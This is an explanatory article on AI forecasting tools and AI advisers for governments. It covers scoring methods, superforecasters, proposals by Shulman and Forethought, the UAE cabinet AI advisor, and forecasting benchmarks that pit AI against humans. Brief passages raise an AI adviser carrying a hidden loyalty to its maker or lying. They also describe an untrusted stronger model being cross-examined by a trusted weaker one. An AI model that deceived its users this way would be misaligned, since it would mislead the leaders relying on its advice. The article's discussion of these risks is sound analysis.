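# AI forecasting and strategic advice for leaders during the transition to advanced AI

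## What advice leaders need and how forecasts are scored

An AI adviser is an AI system that gives a decision-maker forecasts, analysis or recommendations but does not make the decision. Some researchers propose that governments adopt AI advisers for the AI transition, the period in which AI systems come to match and then exceed people at most intellectual work. The proposal builds on older decision aids, which are formal tools for informing decisions, such as statistical models and forecasting panels. Much of what researchers know about judging these tools comes from weather forecasting and from forecasting tournaments that the American intelligence community funded.

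A government may have to choose whether to restrict a new model whose abilities alarm its security services, whether to fund defences against AI-assisted attacks, whether to negotiate a treaty with rivals, or whether to slow development at home while others carry on. On 30 November 2026 the British Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that nations must unite behind the principle that humans always keep control of AI (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). At the same session, the MP Liam Byrne asked how the country should upgrade its defences, and Burnham replied by reading from a letter that the AI Security Institute, a government body, had sent him the day before (transcript in Byrne, *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*, 2026). According to the letter, AI companies now use AI to build their next models, and there is evidence that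 this speeds up development, but "how far this goes is highly uncertain."

So the Prime Minister had a description of the present and a warning about the future without numbers. He may have needed more, depending on what he was trying to decide.

### Four kinds of advice

A health minister deciding how to defend hospitals against attacks could get four kinds of advice. An adviser could describe which hospitals attackers hit last year and what current AI models can do without expert help. It could estimate the chance that an attack will close an emergency department for more than a day before the end of next year. It could estimate how far a £200 million security programme would lower that chance. Or it could recommend that the minister spend the money.

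Unlike the other kinds of advice, the recommendation requires a view about what matters. £200 million spent on security can't be spent on cancer care. Two ministers could accept the same facts and probabilities and still disagree, because one gives more weight to preventing a rare disaster than to a steady, visible benefit. An AI adviser that goes straight to "spend the money" has taken a position on that trade-off, and the minister may not know where that position came from.

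Some kinds of advice are also easier to check than others. Officials can check a description immediately, and they can check a probability once the forecast date has passed, at least over a run of cases. An estimate of a policy's effect is much harder to check, because nobody observes what would have happened if the country had chosen differently. Recommendations never get a score. Nearly all the hard evidence on the quality of forecasters, human or machine, therefore concerns probabilities, and a good record on those is only indirect evidence that the same adviser's recommendations deserve trust.

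### Questions that have answers

Scoring a probability requires a question that will have a clear answer. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025), a regularly updated test of AI forecasters, describes a forecasting question as one that asks for a probabilistic prediction of a future event. One of its templates asks whether, by a stated date, the number of protests in Niger will have risen at least 10% above this month's value, according to a named conflict database. This question specifies the quantity, threshold, deadline and source of the answer in advance, while "Will AI become dangerous?" specifies none of them. A question's resolution is the moment when its answer becomes known and scoring can begin.

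The probability also has to be a number. In 1961 President Kennedy asked the US joint chiefs of staff to assess a plan to invade Cuba at the Bay of Pigs. According to *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019), the chiefs put the odds of success at roughly 30% but wrote that the plan had "a fair chance". The report's author, Brigadier General David Gray, later explained that they had expected readers to take this as "not too good", but Kennedy allegedly took it as something better. A number might not have stopped the invasion, but it would have given Kennedy his advisers' actual estimate.

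### The Brier score and calibration

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, named after a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau. For a yes-or-no question it is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome:

Brier score = (f − o)²

Here f is the stated probability, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecast of 0.8 scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and zero is perfect. Someone who answers 0.5 to every question scores 0.25 on each, so 0.25 is a useful baseline for a forecaster who knows nothing. A forecaster's overall score is the average over many questions.

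Squaring the gap looks arbitrary, but it has a purpose. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a score that would not tempt forecasters to say something other than what they believed. Suppose a forecaster thinks the true chance is p but states f. The score she should expect is

p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = (f − p)² + p(1 − p)

She can't control the second term. The first is smallest, at zero, when f equals p, so she does best by stating her real belief. If she believes 0.8, she expects to score 0.16 by saying 0.8 and a worse 0.20 by rounding up to 1 to sound decisive. Brier wrote that a forecaster "is fooling nobody but himself" if he puts down only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them.

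Brier's original formula adds up the squared gaps for every possible outcome, both rain and no rain, so on a two-outcome question it gives exactly twice the figure above and runs from 0 to 2. On that scale, the forecast of 0.8 scores 0.08 if it rains and 1.28 if it doesn't. The best-known tournament papers use the 0–2 scale and *ForecastBench* uses 0–1, so anyone who compares them without halving the tournament scores will think machines have improved on people far more than they have.

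Calibration is a different property, the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a forecaster is well calibrated, the events she gives 70% happen about 70% of the time. Leaders want this, but calibration alone doesn't make forecasts useful. In Brier's own example, it rained on three occasions out of ten. A forecaster who said 0.3 every time would have been perfectly calibrated but no help in deciding when to carry an umbrella. She would have scored 0.21 on the 0–1 scale, while the actual forecasts in the example, which varied with the weather, scored a better 0.10 or so. The difference comes from discrimination, the ability to give high probabilities to events that happen and low ones to events that don't.

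A forecaster's score also depends on how hard the questions are. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) point out in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* that rain is harder to predict in Philadelphia than in Tucson because Philadelphia's weather varies more. A Brier score of 0.15 therefore means little without knowing the questions, and a fair contest gives both sides the same ones.

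A single question is also weak evidence of which forecasters are better. In September 2011 the tournament that Mellers and colleagues describe asked whether a lethal confrontation involving government forces would occur in the South or East China Sea by the end of the year. The best forecasters started at roughly 20%, the usual rate for a period of that length, and lowered their estimates as the weeks passed. On 11 December the event occurred when a Chinese fisherman fatally stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer. On the 0–1 scale, where higher scores are worse, the teams with training in probability averaged 0.72, while untrained people working alone averaged about 0.66. Over the whole set of questions the trained teams were clearly better, so a leader who judged the two groups on this question alone would have chosen the weaker one.

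### Where superforecasters come from

The idea that some people are reliably good at forecasting comes mostly from Philip Tetlock, a political scientist and psychologist. He recruited 284 pundits for a study, and they made 82,000 predictions between 1983 and 2003, according to Quillette's *Inside the Superforecasters* (2015). From 2011 to 2015, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, the research wing of the US intelligence community, sponsored four yearly tournaments. Five university teams competed to put the most accurate probabilities on events such as leadership changes, pandemics and negotiations. The Good Judgment Project, whose members included Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won each year by a wide margin.

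About 2,250 volunteers started the first year. At the end of it, the researchers put the top 2%, sixty people they called superforecasters, into five teams of twelve. If the sixty had just been lucky, their scores should have fallen back towards the average in the second year. Mellers and colleagues found no sign of that. On forecasts made in the first week of a question, when least is known, the superforecasters averaged about 0.13 on the 0–1 scale, against 0.19 to 0.20 for ordinary teams.

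It is less clear how much of that gap was due to talent, because the superforecasters, once selected, also worked alongside one another and worked much harder. They averaged 7.8 predictions per question, compared with 1.6 for members of regular teams. Software can sustain this kind of effort more easily than people, who find it tedious. The questions stayed open for 102 days on average and 418 at most, so the record shows skill over months, and leaders can't assume that it extends to questions about the 2030s. Superforecasters have nonetheless become the human standard for AI forecasters, and *ForecastBench* compares the two on the same questions.

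### When accuracy changes a decision

A better forecast is worth having only if somebody would do something different because of it. Meteorologists have a small model for this, which Richardson, in *Predictability and economic value*, sets out. A decision-maker can pay a cost C for protection. If she does not pay and the bad event occurs, she suffers a loss L. When the chance of the event is p, going without protection costs pL on average, so she should pay whenever pL is greater than C, or in other words whenever

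p > C/L

If protection costs 10 and prevents a loss of 100, a leader should pay for it when the probability of the loss is above 0.1. At a forecast of 0.05, the expected loss is 5, so she should take the risk. At 0.15, the expected loss is 15, so she should pay. An official might well call both forecasts "very unlikely", although they lead to opposite choices, while forecasts of 0.5 and 0.7 sound quite different but both justify paying.

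A mistake that doesn't affect the leader's decision can worsen an adviser's Brier score more than one that does. Suppose the true chance is 0.15 and the adviser gives 0.05. By the formula above, the mistake adds 0.01 to the adviser's expected score. The leader goes unprotected and loses 15 on average, when she could have paid 10 for protection. Now suppose the true chance is 0.7 and the adviser gives 0.5. This mistake adds 0.04, four times as much, but the leader loses nothing because she buys protection either way. An adviser could therefore climb a leaderboard by correcting mistakes of the second kind while still making the first kind, which harm the leader.

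Richardson shows that a standard version of the Brier score, which measures improvement over always forecasting the long-run frequency, equals the average value of the forecasts to a population of users whose thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Real thresholds seem to cluster near the low end of that range. In the studies he collects, the ratio of cost to loss is 0.02 to 0.05 for orchard owners and 0.125 for gritting winter roads. A government weighing a fairly cheap precaution against a catastrophe also has a low threshold, so it should care a great deal whether its adviser can distinguish a 2% risk from a 10% risk.

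The threshold for acting depends on the user's stakes. If protection cost 60 instead of 10, the leader should act only if the probability were above 0.6. Forecasts of 0.5 and 0.7 would then lead her to different decisions, while forecasts of 0.05 and 0.15 would both lead her not to act. This is a good reason to ask an adviser for probabilities rather than just a recommendation to "act now", which already depends on somebody's threshold. Ministries with different stakes can each compare the probabilities with their own threshold.

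Among other simplifications, the simple model assumes that protection works completely. If a security programme only halves the chance of an attack, it saves half the expected loss, and the threshold for action doubles to 0.2. A forecast of 0.15, which justified action under the simple model, no longer does. The estimate of the policy's effect can therefore matter as much as the probability, and it is harder to check.

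The model also assumes that the leader cares only about average expense over many decisions and, as Richardson notes, that every consequence has a numerical value. Neither assumption fits a treaty or a war well. *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses* (Stephenson, 2025) relaxes the first assumption. Its worked example uses the same ratio of 1 to 10, with a hazard that strikes one day in thirty. To minimize the average loss, the forecasting system should raise a false alarm on about 8% of safe days, but to limit losses in an unusually bad month, it should do so on about 23%. Leaders who fear ruin more than expense therefore have reason to want an adviser who raises more false alarms, though measures of accuracy can't determine how many more.

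### How a good adviser can fail to help

All of this assumes that the leader uses the forecast sensibly, but people can trust a machine too much or too little.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should have prompted doubt. *Article 14* of the European Union's AI Act (European Commission), which covers human oversight, defines it as relying automatically or too heavily on a high-risk system's output, and singles out systems that give people information or recommendations for decisions. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, note that this is the only psychological bias the Act names, though the phenomenon is old and well documented in aviation. They doubt it would be easy to prove in a given case, because for many decisions nobody knows what the unbiased answer would have been.

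Psychologists divide the resulting mistakes into omission and commission errors, following a definition by Mosier and colleagues quoted in *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring software. In an omission error, people miss a problem because the system did not flag it, as when the adviser gives no warning of an attack and the analysts stop looking. In a commission error, people wrongly do what the system tells them, as when a minister acts on a recommendation that an embassy cable on the same desk contradicts. Relying on a machine is not an error in itself, but it becomes a bias when people let the machine's output replace their own checking.

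The opposite failure is algorithm aversion. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, gave this name to people's habit of choosing a human forecaster over a more accurate statistical one, and proposed that seeing the algorithm err is a large part of the cause. For example, a driver may shrug off his own bad choice of route but stop trusting the satnav after it makes the same mistake. Later writers have used the term more broadly. Filiz, Judek and colleagues (2023), in *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity*, collect some two dozen definitions, several of which cover general distrust of algorithms. They argue for a narrow definition, in which the person knows that the algorithm is better and rejects it anyway. This definition is fairer to leaders. A president who ignores an AI adviser with no track record is being careful,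 and should be called averse only for ignoring one with a good record.

Even a good record may not protect an adviser, because good probabilistic advice often looks wrong. The leader in the earlier example, whose threshold is 0.1, would pay for protection every time if an adviser correctly gave her a probability of 0.15 on twenty separate occasions. On about seventeen of those occasions, she would spend 10 to prevent an event that was not coming.

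## Proposals for AI advisers to governments

In a 2024 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, the researcher Carl Shulman argued that honest and highly capable AI advisers would have prevented most of the harm of COVID-19. He meant systems far better than those of 2024, which he thought were poor at forecasting. *Design sketches* (2026), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the AI transition, takes up a more modest version of the idea. It describes three tools that developers could start building now and what might go wrong with each.

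### What advice might have changed in the pandemic

Shulman puts the damage from COVID-19 at more than $10 trillion and thinks that spending $100 billion a year on prevention in the years before the outbreak would have been worthwhile. He gives no annual probability of a pandemic, but the cost-loss rule gives the break-even point. Dividing $100 billion by $10 trillion gives 0.01, so the spending makes sense if it removes a yearly risk of more than 1%, or if it halves a yearly risk of more than 2%. An adviser would have had to persuade a finance minister that the risk was, say, 3% rather than 0.3%.

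Shulman suggests that once patients reached hospitals in Wuhan, local officials may have withheld bad news from their superiors because a panic could hurt their careers. AI advisers at the top of the Chinese government could have combined the mixed reports from below and estimated the chance of an outbreak that would cost trillions and damage the party. AI advisers to the local officials could have told them what to do in light of the country's aims. An official who followed that advice could have pointed to it if someone later complained.

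Shulman says the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention stopped anyone else from testing for the virus while it botched and delayed its own test. An AI adviser that the White House trusted could have forecast how the delay would affect the epidemic and the president's chances of re-election, and recommended overruling the agency. It could also have pressed for challenge trials, which deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine sooner, and identified the committees and rules that were delaying them.

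Shulman thinks Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that paid for mass production of vaccines in advance, deserved at least ten times its budget, and that European countries that haggled over prices lost $10 or $100 for every dollar they saved. He offers these as rough magnitudes and does not derive them. They also benefit from the hindsight that several of the vaccines worked. In the spring of 2020, an honest adviser would have had to assign a significant probability to failure, and politicians were afraid of the embarrassment of funding vaccines that failed.

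### The premises that carry the weight

Shulman's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Much of governing is intellectual work, such as interpreting reports and comparing policies, and AI will make that work cheap and plentiful.
2. AI systems that learn to predict accurately will answer questions about politics, economics and foreign states better than existing experts do.
3. Leaders will follow good advice because it helps them get results and stay in power.
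4. Leaders, and their rivals, will be able to verify that the advice is honest.
5. Decisions will therefore improve at every stage where a false belief or a frightened official now spoils them.

Whether AI can learn to forecast politics is much less clear than whether it can make intellectual work cheap. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Shulman, raised the sceptical argument that some social questions may be unanswerable without experiments that nobody can run, however capable the AI. Shulman replied that some people already do better on such questions than others, so there must be a skill to improve. The superforecasters' record supports him for forecasts months ahead, but it can't show how much better a more capable mind would do.

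Shulman himself says the training would be hard. Suppose a developer takes a model that has read nothing written after 2002, asks it about the years that followed, and corrects its mistakes. Correcting it about the 2008 recession also teaches it something about unemployment and public health in 2009, so its answers on those subjects no longer test its foresight. Predicting what will happen to a million different workers gives close to a million separate lessons, but predicting the world economy gives very few because there is only one. An adviser could therefore have enormous practice on small questions and hardly any independent tests on the kind that cabinets face. Shulman proposes building up general reasoning where data is plentiful and keeping the rare large events for checking it.

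Much of the advice in his pandemic story, such as replacing an official to get the vaccine sooner, also depends on estimates of a policy's effect, which are harder to check than forecasts.

### Would leaders listen?

Shulman argues that AI advisers could be useful to governments even if much of the public doesn't trust them. People already in power could have allies build an adviser, or at least audit it, and they have a strong interest in policies that work. They are also short of experts they can trust. A president who wants a vaccine quickly can't place a competent loyalist in every office where the project might stall, but copies of an AI adviser could monitor the project in all of them. If the public could consult the same adviser, politicians could cite it to defend unpopular decisions, and they would look worse if they ignored it and things went wrong.

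Wiblin replied that politics is a contest, and that an opposition party might ask its own AI advisers how to delay the vaccine until after the election. Shulman thinks such sabotage helps a party only when voters blame the wrong people, and that voters with good advisers would be harder to fool. He adds that even 5% of the electorate could decide elections by voting on an honest estimate of which party would leave them better off. He may be right, but this answer requires part of the public to trust the AI advisers too, a requirement he had just avoided.

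According to Shulman, the people who understood vaccines best were already the most likely to believe that vaccine development could go much faster. So the right advice existed, but politicians couldn't tell which experts were giving it. An AI adviser would have helped mainly by being more credible than the experts who agreed with it.

*How AI can transform policymaking* (Gilbert, 2026) describes a £3.7 billion British reform of 2014 that handed the supervision of many former prisoners to 21 private companies and paid them by results. Figures on reoffending take two years to arrive, and nobody can attribute them to a particular company. The Ministry of Justice had forecast £10.4 billion in economic benefits. Instead, the number of new offences per reoffender rose by 22%, and ending the contracts early cost another £467 million. Gilbert, who used to lead the British government's AI incubator,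 says nearly all such failures happen because nobody asked the right questions, especially of the people who must deliver the policy. But she also reports that probation staff objected to this reform and that the ministry went ahead without a pilot. The same objection from an AI adviser would have changed the outcome only if ministers had given it more weight than they gave their staff's.

### How rivals could come to trust an adviser

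Shulman calls the ability of different parties to trust an AI's honesty "a potentially absolutely critical linchpin". His proposed test relies on agreement between people who distrust one another. Computer scientists on the left and on the right would each train a model, or take an existing one, and reward it only for accurate predictions. They would then use interpretability techniques, which examine a model's internal workings, to find what the model treats as true, and compare answers. If every faction that followed the procedure got the same result, as scientists of every religion do for the age of the dinosaurs, a voter who understood none of the details would still have a reason to believe it.

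The comparison with geologists slightly overstates how much agreement between AI models would show. Geologists can examine different rocks, but models from rival camps may have been trained on much the same text and so make the same mistakes. Agreement would be good evidence that neither camp had rigged its model, but weaker evidence that the answer was correct.

The method also works best once the technology is mature and everyone has it. Early on, a country that is behind in AI can't build an equally good adviser to check the leading country's, and the leading country won't want to hand over the model that gives it bargaining power. Even if the weaker country got the model, Shulman thinks it would struggle to rule out a hidden loyalty to the model's maker. As a partial remedy, he suggests that a weaker model its owner trusts could cross-examine a stronger, untrusted one under strict rules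 of evidence. Checking an argument is often easier than finding it, so this questioning could make lies hard to sustain. He hopes it would settle some critical questions.

### From a vague worry to a probability

Forethought starts from what language models can already do. Its first tool, "ambient superforecasting", would take a question in ordinary language and return a probability with an explanation. The health minister who was weighing a £200 million security programme for hospitals could use it as follows. (The numbers are invented.)

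She types, "Will AI-assisted attacks cripple our hospitals?" The tool first looks for more precise versions of the question. One is whether a cyberattack will close an emergency department in England for more than 24 hours before the end of next year, according to the health service's incident reports. Another is whether attacks will force hospitals to cancel more than 10,000 appointments in that time. She picks the closure question, which no longer mentions AI because incident reports rarely establish whether the attackers used it.

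Next the tool finds comparable cases, which forecasters call a reference class. If such closures happened in two of the past ten years, the starting estimate is 20%, while 15 closures in 50 country-years across similar health systems would give 30%. The tool then searches for reasons to depart from these figures, such as news that attack software has become cheaper or that many hospitals have replaced their oldest machines. A model trained for forecasting combines this evidence into an estimate of 35%. Finally, the tool explains the number to the minister and warns her where it might miss her real concern. For example, a month of slow computers could harm more patients than one closed department but would not count as a closure.

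Forethought considers a basic version of this within reach, and in February 2026 it judged current systems comparable to strong human forecasters. They should be fairly easy to improve, since developers can train them on the results of forecasting questions that have resolved. Their forecasts on unfamiliar questions are more doubtful, because language models are inconsistently calibrated and often fail to recognise when a question is unlike anything in their training. Some of the most important questions also have the fewest comparable cases. A forecaster estimating the risk of hospital attacks can start from a count of two bad years in ten, but there is no such count for the first year in which AI systems run most AI research. Forethought suggests the tool could at least warn users about subjects where its record is weak, but it would first need a record on those subjects.

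### From a probability to hundreds of futures

The minister now knows the risk but not whether her programme would reduce it. To help her find out, Forethought proposes "scenario planning on tap". The tool would first fill in the details of the situation and ask her about the ones that matter, such as which hospitals get the money first. It would then list the main actors, perhaps a criminal gang, several hospital managers, a software supplier and the Treasury. A language model would play each of them, as people do in a war game, and another would act as game master. If the gang attacked a hospital that had just upgraded its systems, the game master would decide whether the attack succeeded, and the story would move forward a step.

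The tool repeats this hundreds of times and analyses the resulting stories. Suppose it simulates 500 futures without the programme and 500 with it, and a department closes in 175 of the first set (35%) and 90 of the second (18%). It might also report that most closures followed a breach at the shared software supplier, which the programme doesn't cover. That finding could be very useful to the minister, who can ask her officials about it the same afternoon.

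The 17-point difference deserves more suspicion. Luck accounts for some of it. With 500 runs, the standard error on the 35% figure is

√(0.35 × 0.65 / 500) ≈ 0.021

or about two percentage points, and 50,000 runs would cut it to a fifth of a point. But extra runs do nothing about a biased game master. If the model has an exaggerated idea of how well upgraded systems resist attack, every run inherits the error. Forethought concedes that such biases "would contaminate everything downstream". The damage to the decision could be large. If the programme really lowers the risk by 17 points, it is worth £200 million when a closure costs more than about £1.2 billion. If the true effect is 5 points, a closure would have to cost more than £4 billion.

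Nobody can directly check the difference between the futures with and without the programme, because it is an estimate of a policy's effect. The forecasting tool could anchor the futures without the programme, and Forethought hopes that better forecasts will lead to better game masters. Scenarios about 2030 can't be even partly tested until 2030. In the meantime, developers can replay historical episodes, compare the near-term parts of a scenario with expert forecasts, and look for inconsistencies. Forethought thinks none of these checks fully settles whether the runs capture how the world works or are just coherent stories. It defends the scenario tool on the more modest ground that scenario planning was always meant to stretch people's thinking.

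A scenario planner who commented on Forethought's *AI tools for strategic awareness*, a summary of the proposal, doubts that automation would keep even that benefit. The commenter wrote that the main value often comes from putting the relevant people in a room and making them think about the future. Leaders who receive finished scenarios may lose that skill, and may accept four options from a computer when someone with local knowledge would have suggested a fifth. The British government still does this work by hand. *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (Aldane, 2026) reports on a set from the Government Office for Science, which wants officials to test their policies against several plausible futures for AI. A team can discuss five scenarios in a morning, but nobody will read 1,000 simulated ones, so users of the automated version would rely heavily on the summary.

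### Reading what is already public

Forethought's third tool would automate open-source intelligence (OSINT), the analysis of publicly available information, which takes intelligence agencies and investigative journalists many hours. It would keep a database of facts and earlier inferences about organisations and people. When a news story appeared, the tool would compare it with the database, infer what the people involved might want, and give the user a page of the most important points. In one suggested use, a company blames a hack on a foreign state while its competitors blame an insider. The tool assigns a 23% probability to the first account and 77% to the second, shows the evidence for each, and lets readers substitute their own starting assumptions.

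Percentages like these may be less reliable than they look. Forethought notes that plausible theories are easy to generate and that public information is sometimes not enough to show which is right. The most valuable information is often private, so agencies with secret sources would keep their advantage. Organisations that expect a machine to read all their statements would also choose more carefully what to reveal. Forethought guesses that the tool would still do more good than harm, but isn't confident.

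### Who would use the tools first

Forethought expects all three tools to be most beneficial if many people have them, but it also expects governments and companies to be the main users at first, because good results may take a lot of time and computation. If accuracy keeps rising with the amount of computation a user buys, the richest actors will get the most accurate results and can use them to outmanoeuvre everyone else. Forethought raises this problem, and adds that the tools could help schemers plan ways to benefit at the public's expense. It calls its overall optimism "a judgement call that's worth revisiting". Shulman, who is also optimistic on balance, worries about rulers who tune their advisers to reward loyalty and end up believing their own propaganda.

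If people trust the tools more than the tools' performance warrants, they will make badly calibrated decisions, so Forethought wants developers to publish where their systems do poorly.

For now, the problem is getting anyone to use AI advisers. Even a tool that would benefit a whole organisation needs someone inside it who is willing to risk their reputation and budget on it, and Forethought advises developers to work out who that might be and what they would want. In Shulman's account, by contrast, following the AI's advice protects an official from blame. Both are probably right at different times. An AI with a well-known record can shield an official from blame, but the first official to rely on an unknown one is exposed and may have to justify that decision to a parliamentary committee.

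### What governments have built

*Design sketches for a more sensible world*, the overview of Forethought's series, also proposes "automated deep briefings", in which software gathers the relevant facts before a decision. The tools that British officials have tried are closer to this than to forecasting software. Nesta, a British innovation charity, built Policy Atlas to find and summarise evidence about policies from around the world. *What are the most impactful use cases for AI in policymaking* is a report by Policy Atlas and Kanders (2026) on their own product. They interviewed officials and former advisers about a first version in the summer of 2025, then let departments use a later one on live policy questions for several weeks at a time. The Department of Health and Social Care supplied 40 users. The team collected usage data and comments, which can show whether officials found the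 tool helpful but not whether they chose better policies. Software like this could find comparable cases for the minister, but it would not give her the 35% estimate.

Private companies offer probabilities. Tech.eu's *Mantic which claims to forecast global events emerges from stealth* (2025) covers a start-up that pitches automated forecasts of geopolitical shocks and supply-chain disruption to business and political leaders. The company claims its system can rival superforecasters.

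The United Arab Emirates has gone much further in giving AI a formal role in government. In June 2025 its prime minister announced that a National Artificial Intelligence System would become an advisory member of the cabinet, and of the boards of all federal bodies and government companies, from January 2026 (Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid announces government reshuffle*). On 2 September 2026 the cabinet launched a "Cabinet AI Advisor" consisting of 32 specialised AI advisers. They assess each proposal's financial, economic, social and environmental impact, compare it with practice abroad, and make recommendations from an approved set of sources, according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting, outlines three priorities for government*. The system also connects new proposals to past cabinet decisions and monitors how ministries carry out decisions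 (The National's *Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid announces AI curriculum for all schools in UAE* (2026)). Two weeks later Abu Dhabi, the largest emirate, held its first executive council meeting with a similar AI platform, and AI tools shaped the discussion of major public programmes (The National's *Sheikh Khaled chairs first Abu Dhabi Executive Council meeting* (2026)).

The Emirati system goes straight to recommendations, a kind of advice that is never scored. The official announcement mentions national priorities as one basis for them, so ministers know something about whose values the system applies, but not how it trades one priority against another. The announcement mentions no probabilities and no test of accuracy. If the system recorded a numerical prediction for every policy it recommended, its monitoring could test those predictions with little extra effort, and ministers would have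 a track record within a year or two.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, a policy group in Washington, and co-authors at the Foundation for American Innovation and the AI developer DeepMind have proposed requiring algorithms to explain their recommendations to a human official. The official would have to formally approve any high-stakes outcome. The Emirati cabinet may be testing how far such a safeguard can be loosened. At the September meeting, it also approved a system for issuing cabinet decisions with support from the AI Advisor, to keep work going and speed it up. The Dubai Media Office says this happens "within a governed framework" but does not specify which decisions a minister must still approve.

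## Tournaments between AI and human forecasters

Governments can judge how seriously to take an AI adviser's probabilities by looking at contests in which AI systems and skilled people forecast future events. The main ones are *ForecastBench*, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, whose president is Philip Tetlock, and FutureEval, run by the forecasting platform Metaculus. In FutureEval, bots compete against Pro forecasters, whom Metaculus pays to serve as a human benchmark because of their strong records on the site. People were ahead in both contests in 2025. By the summer of 2026, neither contest showed a clear difference between the best AI systems and the best people, and forecasters have since disagreed about what that result means.

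### How a forecasting bot works

The strongest competitors are usually language models inside a scaffold, which is software that makes the model search, reason in steps and combine several forecasts. The company Cassi had the top AI entrant on ForecastBench in July 2026, and *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, includes the company's description of its scaffold.

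Suppose the question is whether US health authorities will report 10,000 or more human cases of H5 bird flu by the end of the year. Cassi's system first generates smaller questions, which might include how many cases the authorities have reported so far and whether the virus has begun to spread between people. It then writes search queries, retrieves recent pages and discards stale or irrelevant ones. Several models read the remaining pages, and each makes a forecast. In the version the company described, the models were OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5. Finally, another model reads their reasoning and chooses a probability. Because it reads the arguments, it can give more weight to a forecaster that found the decisive fact than to one that missed it, whereas a plain average would weight them equally.

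Cassi adds a step for questions from prediction platforms, where a market price or pooled forecast already gives a probability. If the system's answer is far from that probability, a model reviews the answer and may revise it. This step improved Cassi's Brier score by nearly 0.01 when the best AI entrants trailed the superforecasters by 0.017.

Elaborate scaffolds may not be necessary. xAI gave an early version of its Grok 4.20 model the question and tools to search the web, search the social network X and run code, then averaged eight forecasts. This entry tied with Cassi's.

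Bots have an advantage over human forecasters in tedious research. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, De Neufville (2026) describes how a bot from Preseen, a forecasting company he works with, read election results in Amharic from the Ethiopian electoral board's PDF files to answer one question and monitored Vatican newsletters for another. He says a language model can do in half an hour the research that would take him a week. A year earlier, he had written that such models could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions.

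### ForecastBench and its human baseline

ForecastBench has a new set of 500 yes-or-no questions every two weeks. Software generates half of them, called dataset questions, from public statistics and records. One from September 2025 was whether the swimmer Summer McIntosh would still hold a particular world record a month later. The other half, called market questions, come from prediction platforms and include some about one-off events, such as whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger explain in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that the overall score gives the two halves equal weight.

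The superforecasters answered their questions in 2024, and today's AI systems answer different ones. Plain Brier scores would reward whoever got the easier set, so the benchmark subtracts a measure of each question's difficulty. For a market question, this measure is the Brier score of the market price. Suppose an event happened after the market price was 0.6 and a forecaster's estimate was 0.7. The market's score is 0.16 and hers is 0.09, so she beat the market by 0.07. If the market price had been 0.95 and her estimate 0.97, she would have beaten it by less than 0.002, so she gets little credit for being right about something nearly certain.

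Dataset questions have no market price, so a statistical model estimates the difficulty of every question and the skill of every forecaster together, using the full record of who answered what. Two tennis players who have never played each other can be ranked in a similar way, by their results against shared opponents. The method is sensible, but each extra step in an indirect comparison adds error, and GPT-4.5 already had no questions in common with the superforecasters.

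The human data in this comparison are quite limited. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), an analysis of the benchmark's public data, reports that 39 superforecasters made their forecasts on a single day, 21 July 2024. By August 2026, 57 of their market questions and 521 of their dataset questions had resolved. The two types of question have equal total weight, so each resolved market question counts about nine times as much as each resolved dataset question.

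In October 2025 the superforecasters had an adjusted Brier score of 0.081 and GPT-4.5, the best model, had 0.101. Bastani and colleagues extended the trend in a straight line and estimated that models would catch up in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one about 41% of the time. The corresponding figure for the xAI and DeepMind entries was 14% to 16%. Cassi's system was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions.

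The benchmark now reports an index that runs from 50, for someone who always answers 50%, to 100, for perfect forecasts. It is 100 × (1 − √Brier score), after the adjustment for difficulty. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, gives the standings that autumn as 68.9 for the superforecasters, 68.8 for the best specialised AI systems, 62.8 for ordinary people and a little over 61 for language models without special tuning. He explains that someone would score 68.9 by giving a 68.9% probability to every event that happened and 31.1% to every event that didn't.

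### Ten Pros against ten bots

In FutureEval, people and bots answer the same questions in the same season, which makes it a cleaner contest in one respect. According to Metaculus, 173 bots forecast on 297 questions in spring 2026, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter and whether OpenAI would file to go public by mid-March. Ten Pros answered 99 of these, and Metaculus hid the Pros' answers from the bots. It formed a team of the ten bots that did best on the remaining questions, so a bot couldn't get into the team through luck on the questions that decided the match. It then combined each team's forecasts, using the median for yes-or-no questions.

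The head-to-head score compares the probabilities that the two teams gave to what actually happened. For a yes-or-no question it is

100 × ln(bots' probability / Pros' probability)

so zero means the teams did equally well and a negative score means the Pros did better. A score of −20 is what the bots would get if they gave 49% to an event that happened and the Pros gave it 60%. At −1.25, the bots would have given it a little over 59%.

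| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
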